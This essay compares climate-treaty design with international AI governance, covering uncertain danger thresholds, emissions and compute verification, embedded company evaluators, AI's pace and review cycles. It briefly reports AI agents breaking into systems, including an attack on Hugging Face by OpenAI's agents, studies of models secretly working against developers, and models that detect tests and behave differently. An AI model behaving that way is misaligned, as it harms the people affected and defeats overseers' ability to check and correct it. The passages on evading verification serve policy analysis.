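The payoffs explain this pattern. Suppose a group is about to buy exactly 150 chips and one player considers skipping a €1 chip. If the threshold is known to be 150, skipping it causes the disaster and costs the player €15.05. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the lost €0.05, so skipping the €1 chip leaves the player €0.80 better off. The ten players together lose €2, but each has the same incentive to skip.

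If the range is *w* chips wide, buying the chip pays only when 15/*w* + 0.05 is more than 1, so *w* must be below about 16. The range from 145 to 155 is narrow enough, at 10 chips wide. The range from 140 to 160 is too wide, at 20, and groups stopped succeeding there. Even with the narrower range, six of the ten groups failed.

Governments have not agreed on any danger threshold for AI, and experts disagree widely about where one might lie. A government that holds back a little may therefore think it has barely reduced the risk, like a player who buys one more chip. But if the disaster cost each player €100 instead of €15, buying the chip would be worth the money even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Governments that feared a large enough catastrophe might likewise cooperate despite great uncertainty about the threshold, provided the others feared it too.

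Better tests might also narrow the range in time. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240. Learning halfway through that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 made no difference. Groups that instead learned it lay between $108 and $132 contributed more and averted disaster more often, but not reliably.

In a later experiment with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, warned groups that they would need to contribute about 150 tokens instead of 100. Groups responded by contributing more, and the results suggest that this made them more likely to reach the old target but may not have been enough for the new one. An AI warning that arrived late could have a similar effect. The experiment also complicates the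 earlier findings, because uncertainty reduced contributions only when the average threshold was 150 tokens, not when it was 100.

### How 1.5°C became a cliff edge

If people cooperate better when they know the threshold, governments might be tempted to declare one. In 2009, the Copenhagen Accord described 2°C as the scientific view of where danger begins, and a year later negotiators were considering 1.5°C. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that there is no such scientific view. Researchers agree that dangerous thresholds exist but not on where they are.

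*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, says that climate targets gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but that many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost, and fell back on the message that "every fraction of a degree matters".

One year above 1.5°C does not breach the Paris goal, which refers to long-term warming. Forster and colleagues expect human-induced warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. Stopping at 1.6°C would still be much better than continuing to 2°C, but people who believed that disaster begins at 1.5°C have less reason to care about the difference.

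The essay finds the same pattern in arguments about when AGI will arrive and how to define it. It questions whether AI will turn from safe to dangerous at one identifiable point, and asks instead which preparations make sense whichever forecast is right. The public could similarly misunderstand compute thresholds by assuming that every model below 10²⁵ FLOP is safe. A series of thresholds, each with its own safeguards, would prevent some of this misunderstanding but would be harder to campaign for than a single number.

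### Imperfect measures in other fields

Regulators often rely on measures that only roughly track the danger. Speed limits save lives, even though a careful driver at 140 kilometres an hour may be safer than a drunk one at 90. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute on similar grounds. They see it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a way of deciding which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act works in much the same way, since the Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the most capable class.

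Regulators can also improve a measure after someone has cheated. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. The European Union later added road tests. AI evaluators could likewise vary their tests and watch how models behave in ordinary use.

This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to test, but a less convincing one for using it to measure how much risk a pledge removes. Traffic engineers can set speed limits using records of millions of crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes for estimating how much risk a given limit prevents.

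## Checking compliance in climate and in AI

Under the Paris Agreement, governments calculate their own emissions, but outsiders can check many of the results against fuel sales, satellite images and measurements of the air. In AI, outsiders can find the data centres and estimate how many chips they hold, but they usually can't tell what the chips are being used for.

### How a country counts its emissions

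Nobody measures the gas from every chimney, exhaust pipe and cow. A government office instead multiplies activity data (how much of something people did) by an emission factor (how much gas each unit of it releases):

emissions = activity data × emission factor

A million tonnes of bituminous coal contains about 25,800 terajoules of energy. With the IPCC's default factor, the entry for burning it is:

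25,800 terajoules × 94.6 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule ≈ 2.4 million tonnes of CO2

The office repeats this for every fuel, industrial process and type of livestock, then adds up the results. Fossil fuel figures are usually the most reliable, because companies record what they buy and sell, and a fuel's carbon content determines how much carbon dioxide it can produce. Exporting countries also keep records, which can be used to detect a false import figure.

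Either number in the formula can still be badly wrong. In 2015 revised Chinese statistics showed that the country had been burning up to 17% more coal a year than it had reported, which raised estimates of its emissions. In the same year *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China* (Liu et al.) reported tests that put the emission factor of Chinese coal on average about 40% below the IPCC default, which lowered the estimates.

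### Review without penalties

Each party puts its inventory into its biennial transparency report, which technical experts review. Some review teams travel to the country, but they meet the officials who compiled the figures and don't inspect power stations. Developing countries may decide for themselves which reporting rules they need to relax. They have to give a reason and a plan for improving, but Kustova and colleagues found that nobody monitors whether countries follow their plans. The researchers also warn that there are too few qualified reviewers.

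After other governments have asked their questions in open session, the last stage is a compliance committee of twelve experts. It can open a case on its own initiative if a party has not submitted a climate plan or a mandatory report, but it needs the party's consent to take up serious and persistent faults in a submitted report. The committee can help the government find advice or funding, recommend an action plan, and at most publish a finding, for example that a report is missing. It has no grounds to act against a government that misses its target but reports this accurately.

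### Checks from space and from the air

Self-reporting can miss large amounts of methane. Inventories of the gas industry have traditionally counted wells, valves and compressors and multiplied each by a typical leak rate, which works poorly when a few broken sites cause most of the pollution. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez and colleagues (2018) combined measurements at facilities with readings from aircraft and estimated that the industry had released 13 million tonnes in 2015, about 60% more than in the official US inventory. Sherwin and colleagues (2024) later analysed nearly a million aerial measurements of sites in six American regions and found emissions about three times the inventory's estimate. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the energy sector worldwide emitted about 80% more methane than countries had reported.

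Satellites can now find many of the largest methane leaks. The European instrument TROPOMI scans most of the planet every day in blocks several kilometres across, and other satellites can then trace a plume to a single facility. UNEP runs an alert system that sends these findings to governments and companies. In October 2025 it reported that they had responded to about 12% of its alerts, up from 1% a year earlier. Better detection has therefore left most of the problem unsolved, because nobody has to act on an alert.

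Carbon dioxide is harder to trace because the air already contains so much of it and plants constantly absorb and release it. The plume from a large power station typically raises the average concentration in the column of air above it by less than 1%. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies that Al Gore helped to found, therefore estimates much of the activity that causes emissions instead. For some power stations, its software analyses satellite images for signs such as vapour from cooling towers, estimates how hard the plant is running, and multiplies the result by an emission factor. This provides an independent check on the activity figure, but not always on the emission factor.

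The clearest success for atmospheric measurement came under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty's parties had reported almost no production. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Although it took about six years to raise the alarm, the method worked well because CFC-11 has no natural source and every country had agreed to stop making it, so any new emissions were suspicious.

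### Why weak checks are tolerable for climate

The revised Chinese coal figures made headlines a few weeks before the Paris conference. Early estimates suggested that the extra coal had released more carbon dioxide each year than Germany emits from all fossil fuels. The negotiators still reached an agreement.

They could do so because hidden emissions do not immediately threaten any other country's security. The extra gas adds slightly to global warming over decades, and other governments can account for it in their next plans. A secret AI project is different if rivals believe it could give its owner a lasting lead. A government that discovers such a project six years late may no longer be able to respond effectively.

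### What a data centre gives away

Training a frontier model takes a large building, a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, power companies know roughly how much electricity it uses, and chipmakers have sales records. An analyst can use this information to estimate what a site could do.

Take a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, and suppose that each chip, with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts:

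1. Dividing 100,000 kilowatts by 1.4 gives about 70,000 chips.
2. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets 40% of that in practice, the site performs 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
3. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

An inspector could therefore conclude that the site can train a model above California's compute threshold in about six weeks. But its operator could instead use the site during those weeks to answer customers' questions or to train ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, and all three uses can look much the same from outside.

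A site's size also affects how often someone has to check it. A one-gigawatt site with the same chips would finish the run in about four days. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a data centre that size takes 12 months, so a satellite analyst would have a year to notice the building but less than a week to notice the run.

Some progress doesn't require a new building. The testing organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, including unreleased models, in its own research. A foreign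 government that counted Anthropic's chips would have missed the better methods and the internal models.

### What a verifier would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that a country would have to prove:

- the models it declares, and their outputs, came from the training and use it describes;
- those models pass the agreed tests;
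- the declared work accounts for all the computing power in its known data centres;
- it has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

The weakest of these checks limits the whole system, because a country that wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The country will build the hidden data centre and face only a 10% chance of being caught.

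When several independent methods check for violations, one can catch what another misses. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of detecting the same violation, the chance that at least one would detect it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Baker and colleagues propose six methods, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. These are only "largely" independent, so their combined chance would be lower than this calculation gives.

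The table covers the six layers, two other common proposals (chip registries and on-site inspections), and the auditors that companies have begun to let in.

| Method | What it could show | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Sales records, serial numbers and spot checks | Could start with new chips; older ones are harder to trace |
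| On-site inspection | Whether a site's chips, wiring and power use match its declaration | Access for foreign inspectors | Technically possible now; no agreement allows it |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip ran | Security features that both sides trust, built into the chip | Parts are in commercial use; hostile states could not yet rely on them |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted | Needs development and testing |
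| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Whether declared work explains the computing power used | Sensors, sealed equipment and a separate trusted cluster | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Legal protection, a safe channel and access to staff | Could start soon; effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and intentions | Spies, satellites and intercepted messages | In use, but hard to share as proof |
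| Auditors inside companies | Test results, safeguards and unreleased models | Broad access and freedom to publish | Early trials in 2026 |

### From registries to sealed sensors

A registry would work best if inspectors also made random visits. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 10,000 (1%) of them. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But they can't sample chips that were never registered. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000, enough to fill two data centres like the one above.

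Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that giving inspectors more access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. But an inspector with enough access to check a model may also have enough to steal it.

Hardware attestation would reduce the need for visitors. A chip would keep a signed record of the software it ran, which a verifier could examine without seeing the model. Cloud companies already use related features to protect customers' data. An international agreement requires much more of these features, because the chip's owner may try to defeat its security, and the other side may have made the chip. China and the United States would each have to trust features in the other's designs. Baker and colleagues want specialists to develop open designs that anyone can examine,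 but chipmakers would then have to adopt them, and countries might have to replace chips already in use.

Power sensors can be fitted to existing machines and support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, which resembles checking a company's spending against its receipts. Over 90 days, the 100-megawatt site could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer can document only one training run of 10²⁶, it has to explain the other 1.2 × 10²⁶. A verifier tests the documents by picking a short stretch of the declared run, repeating it on a trusted cluster and comparing the result with the developer's saved copy. Small jobs could still fall within the sensors' margin of error, which is one reason the proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

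Staff may be the best source of information about secret work, since a large AI project needs many people. A whistleblower programme requires no new technology, but it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. It also has to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which is hard in a country that treats the project as a state secret. The Paris Call's confidential channels for whistleblowers could provide some experience to draw on, though neither the United States nor China has signed it.

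A determined government could probably get round any single one of these methods, and Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable until researchers have made substantial progress and tried hard to break them. Their report is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. They outline a plausible answer to every problem they identify, which is encouraging, but building working devices is much harder than outlining them.

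Verification can also create dangers. Inspectors may leak secrets, and a device that can switch off chips when it detects a violation gives its controller power over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments have no inspectors in one another's data centres, but AI companies have begun to give outsiders access to their models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish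 it.

After the break-ins by AI agents that summer, the companies promised more outside scrutiny. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

The negotiations soon turned to who would control what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a strict say over this, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking for the right to approve whole reports.

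#### What Anthropic has allowed

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators on a lower tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have a narrower task and need permission to publish.

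Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how far this can work. The study began before the September promise and is separate from the embedded team. The evaluators write that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),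 he said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

The access revealed a disagreement that does not appear in Anthropic's own documents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders now know about the dispute but cannot see enough of the evidence to settle it.

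#### What OpenAI has allowed

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

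These are serious investigations by respected groups, but thezvi argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a reader of a pledge most needs to know. OpenAI says the agreements meet the White House Accord, and thezvi thinks it may be right, since the Accord is much less demanding than the pledge. The companies have scheduled some follow-up work, so access may widen.

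OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, which makes interviews less useful, and interviews are one of the few verification methods that need no new technology.

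#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm it already had a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that a group of evaluators has signed an open letter objecting to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR still depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

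Company accounts have a similar problem because firms choose and pay their own auditors, but the law requires an audit and accounting standards define what the auditor checks. Illinois has taken a first step towards this for AI. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

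Even with legal access, auditors have to rely on flawed tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are often a poor guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said tools and other AI agents add more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess". An auditor can therefore confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but nobody can be sure that a model that passes is safe.

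### Whether AI pledges need arms-control checks

Supporters and critics of an AI version of the Paris Agreement disagree most about whether a pledge has any value before inspectors can verify it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares security agreements and concludes that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification as a foundation.

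The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The START treaties on nuclear arms, by contrast, allowed inspections at short notice, and under START I inspectors were at certain sites around the clock.

However, inspectors aren't always the first to discover a violation. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then sent inspectors who confirmed that the country had broken its obligations. People with inside knowledge exposed both the Soviet and the Iranian programmes, which supports funding whistleblower protection before the sensors and secure chips are ready. But exposure by insiders can be slow, as the first important Soviet defector left about 14 years after the convention took effect.

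Arms control has never required certainty that the other side is complying. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, proposed in the 1980s that a treaty was effectively verifiable if the other side could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. For AI, this means comparing the time needed to detect a secret project and respond with the time the project needs to gain a decisive lead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If inspections took place every six months, a 41-day training run could start and finish between visits, and most of that lead could be gone before inspectors arrived. Sensors that report daily would leave months to respond.

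This standard is necessary for a pledge to cap training or stop at a dangerous capability, because a country that keeps such a pledge while its rival cheats may lose what it cares about most. The standard is much less important for pledges to report incidents, publish test methods or protect model weights from theft. Breaking one of these pledges gives a country little advantage over one that keeps it, and several would benefit a government even if nobody else took part. Paris-style reporting is good enough for these pledges, and it could give officials practice in handling the confidential information that stricter checks would require.

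Embedded evaluators don't solve the problem of trust between rival governments. An American nonprofit that Anthropic has invited in can inform American readers, but the Chinese government has no reason to trust its findings, particularly when the company has removed most of the evidence. The US government would have the same reason to doubt Chinese evaluators in a Chinese company.

Protecting secrets is likely to be the hardest part of any system for checking compliance. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it might have exposed proprietary information, and AI companies make the same objection today. Techniques that let a verifier confirm a result without seeing the secrets behind it would weaken that objection. Google DeepMind has piloted a version that protects the evaluator's secrets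 instead, by hiding the test questions from the company. Governments also have a commercial reason to pay for research on these techniques. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign customers use its chips, it might be able to replace some export bans with conditional sales.

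## How fast the risk moves and how fast agreements do

Governments renew their climate pledges every five years, which suits a problem that builds up over decades. If AI pledges followed the same schedule, the models they covered could be obsolete long before the next pledge was due. An inspector who visits a data centre every six months can likewise miss a 41-day training run.

### What delay costs the climate

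Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, so delay makes the necessary cuts steeper by a fairly predictable amount. The carbon budget for 2°C is 1,035 billion tonnes, and emissions are now 43.3 billion tonnes a year. If emissions began to fall now in a straight line, they could take about 48 years to reach zero within that budget, with a cut of 0.9 billion tonnes each year. If they first stayed level for five years, only 38 years would remain for the decline, and each year's cut would have to be about a quarter larger. After ten years of delay, it would have to be about 70% larger.

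This calculation leaves out tipping points and the coal plants that companies would build in the meantime and want to run for decades. Still, a minister can roughly estimate how much harm waiting would do.

Governments took 23 years to move from the 1992 climate convention to the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol took two years to negotiate and more than seven to enter into force, because too few industrialised countries had ratified it. Governments can move faster. The Montreal Protocol followed its parent convention by two and a half years, and the Paris Agreement entered into force in under a year.

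### How much AI changes in one pledge cycle

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. The time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019.

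Progress has since sped up. The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) includes a chart in which the doubling time falls from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. Other estimates are nearer four months. Dividing the length of a pledge cycle by the doubling time gives the number of doublings it holds:

| Time between pledges | One doubling every 207 days | One doubling every four months |
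|---|---|---|
| Five years, as under Paris | 9 doublings: tasks about 450 times longer | 15 doublings: about 33,000 times |
| Two years | 3.5 doublings: 12 times | 6 doublings: 64 times |
| One year | 1.8 doublings: 3.4 times | 3 doublings: 8 times |
| Six months | 0.9 doublings: 1.8 times | 1.5 doublings: 2.8 times |

Fifteen doublings would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person about 16 years. That is a calculation, not a forecast, and nobody has tasks that long to test a model on. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026. GPT-4, released three years earlier, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so the horizon doubled at least eight times between the two models.

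The measure has other limits. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable, the tasks are tidier than most office work, and a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But scores on other kinds of tests have also risen quickly. According to the UN panel, the best models correctly answered 36% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, in 2023 and now answer about 95% correctly.

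World emissions, by comparison, have grown by about 0.8% a year since 2016, or 4% over a five-year cycle. A climate target written in 2025 will therefore still address much the same problem in 2030. Late pledges also matter less for climate. At the end of August 2026, more than 18 months after the deadline, about a fifth of the parties to the Paris Agreement still had no new plan. If the horizon of AI models doubled every four months, it would have doubled more than four times during that delay.

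### Forecasts that differ by decades

Nobody knows how long this pace will last. The first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced in January 2025, recorded a basic disagreement about when the most serious risks might arrive. Perlo notes that some of the experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years.

Forecasts from 2026 are just as far apart:

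- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a strong forecasting record. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The definition is demanding: AI has to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.
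- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for the first general AI system was October 2032 in late July.
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a chance of roughly 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported his estimate in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

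If governments began five-year pledge cycles now, Clark's date would fall in the first half of the first cycle, the Metaculus date in the second cycle, and the experts' date after the fourth. These dates refer to different events, and none is a prediction of when serious harm will begin. Clark also helps run a company that benefits if investors expect fast progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

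Governments can choose a review cycle without settling this dispute. Reviewing AI pledges every year would waste some officials' time if the slower forecasts are right, but if the faster ones are right, a five-year cycle could miss the whole period when limits would have been useful.

### Shorter cycles and standing bodies

The AI summits have been getting further apart. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Each host also set its own agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* recommends replacing this improvised sequence with a more formal structure, and treats how often to meet and what form a secretariat should take as design choices.

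Yearly pledges would be hard work for small governments, and the Paris system already has too few qualified reviewers even though countries report only every two years. An agreement could reduce the work by separating political decisions from technical ones. Ministers might meet every two years to decide which risks to cover, while a permanent body updated the tests and thresholds whenever the evidence changed.

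Countries can design treaties to make technical rules easier to update. Amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea took effect only once two-thirds of its parties had accepted them, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. Under the treaty's 1974 successor, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object. The Montreal Protocol goes further, because if its parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them.

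A US government that calls international control a "globalist scheme" is unlikely to let other countries outvote it on AI. It might accept a body that updates test methods and reporting formats, especially if American companies wanted one set of tests instead of twenty.

The institutions behind an agreement are worth designing well at the start because they are hard to replace. OMFIF's *We need to stop pretending the COP process works* (2025) argues that the climate conferences, which governments designed in 1992, cannot move as fast as the crisis requires. But in Carbon Brief's *Has the Paris Agreement been a success?*, Kaveh Guilanpour of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, asked about reform, preferred "an evolution, not a revolution". Another expert doubted that dismantling the system would produce a stronger one.

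### Commitments that an event triggers

Even a short cycle can miss a sudden advance, so a commitment could take effect after a specified event instead of on a fixed date. The event might be a serious incident, a test result or a training run above a certain size.

Some aid agencies already work this way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes programmes that give households cash when drought or crop failure is forecast, before those households have used up their other ways of coping. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that families then eat more regular and varied meals. The agencies settle the terms of payment in advance, so they don't have to negotiate them during a famine.

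A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If a capability doubles every *d* months and governments need *r* months to act, then:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(*r*/*d*)

Suppose governments feared any model that could do tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and the length of task models could do, their time horizon, doubled every four months. If governments needed six months to act, they would have to start when a model's horizon reached about 57 hours. METR cannot reliably measure a horizon that long, so nobody could say for certain when a model had reached it. If they needed 18 months, they would have to start at about seven hours, which the best models had already passed by February 2026.

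Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. The head of the World Health Organization declares global health emergencies on the advice of an expert committee. In January 2020 the committee was divided over COVID-19, and the declaration came a week later. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold. An agreement could reduce such delays by presuming that a model has crossed a threshold unless its developer can show that it hasn't. Anthropic took roughly this approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

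A good argument for agreeing on limits before any developer has the capability in question is that no government yet knows whose companies will reach it first, and nobody is making money from it. But a promise about a distant capability is easy to make, and the developer may regret it as the capability gets closer, as happened with the weakened pause pledges. An advance commitment therefore needs something to enforce it, such as a law or an agreement by chip suppliers to stop deliveries.

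### Rules that age badly

Rapid progress is also an argument against making rules early. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the text had no rules for general-purpose models, which are now the law's most discussed subject. Lawmakers wrote those rules during the negotiations and did much of the work after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An international treaty signed in 2021 with the same gap would have been much harder to correct.

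A mistaken rule can last for decades if some parties benefit from it. The 1992 convention listed the countries it treated as developed, and the Kyoto Protocol set targets only for countries on that list. China was not on it, so it had no target even after it became the world's largest emitter in about 2006. Perlo recounts that American politicians have attacked China's status as a developing country for years. In 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". An early AI agreement could make a similar mistake by placing duties only on the countries that lead today.

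This objection is strongest against specific numbers and lists. A compute limit weakens as training methods improve, and a list of dangerous capabilities may leave out the one that matters most. Duties to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers or admit outside evaluators depend much less on how models work. Negotiators could write these duties into the treaty itself and put the numbers and lists in an annex that expires, as Finke's five-year cap would, or that a technical body can change.

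### What scientific panels can settle

The idea of an IPCC for AI is several years old. In October 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested starting with a body like the IPCC and said the world could not afford to delay its response, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*.

The IPCC has completed six rounds of reports since 1990, roughly one every six or seven years. Government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow, but it makes the findings awkward for a government to dispute later.

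The AI bodies are much faster. The International AI Safety Report has appeared about once a year, with two shorter updates between its first and second editions. The UN panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. According to the United Nations (2026), they will publish a full report in 2027 and shorter briefs on particular topics as needed. They serve in a personal capacity and do not need governments to approve their reports.

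The panel has given up some political weight for this speed, since no government has endorsed its conclusions. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a science panel must be independent of governments, but that governments must also see it as legitimate. He warns that an institution loses its authority when it fails to maintain this balance.

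The panel also agrees on much less than the IPCC does. Its members broadly agree that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. They could not reach confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or how much it raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. They found little evidence on whether existing governance tools work. Their mandate excludes military uses.

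They call the resulting difficulty an evidence dilemma: policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates the problem. It took place between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), days after the panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

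### What governments did with the science in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a study of the national statements by three legal scholars, found very little in them about where governments might work to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The theme most likely to produce commitments was access to the technology.

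The earlier consultations had suggested the same. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) saw a deeper disagreement over what AI governance should achieve, and found the United States and China reluctant to engage with collective commitments.

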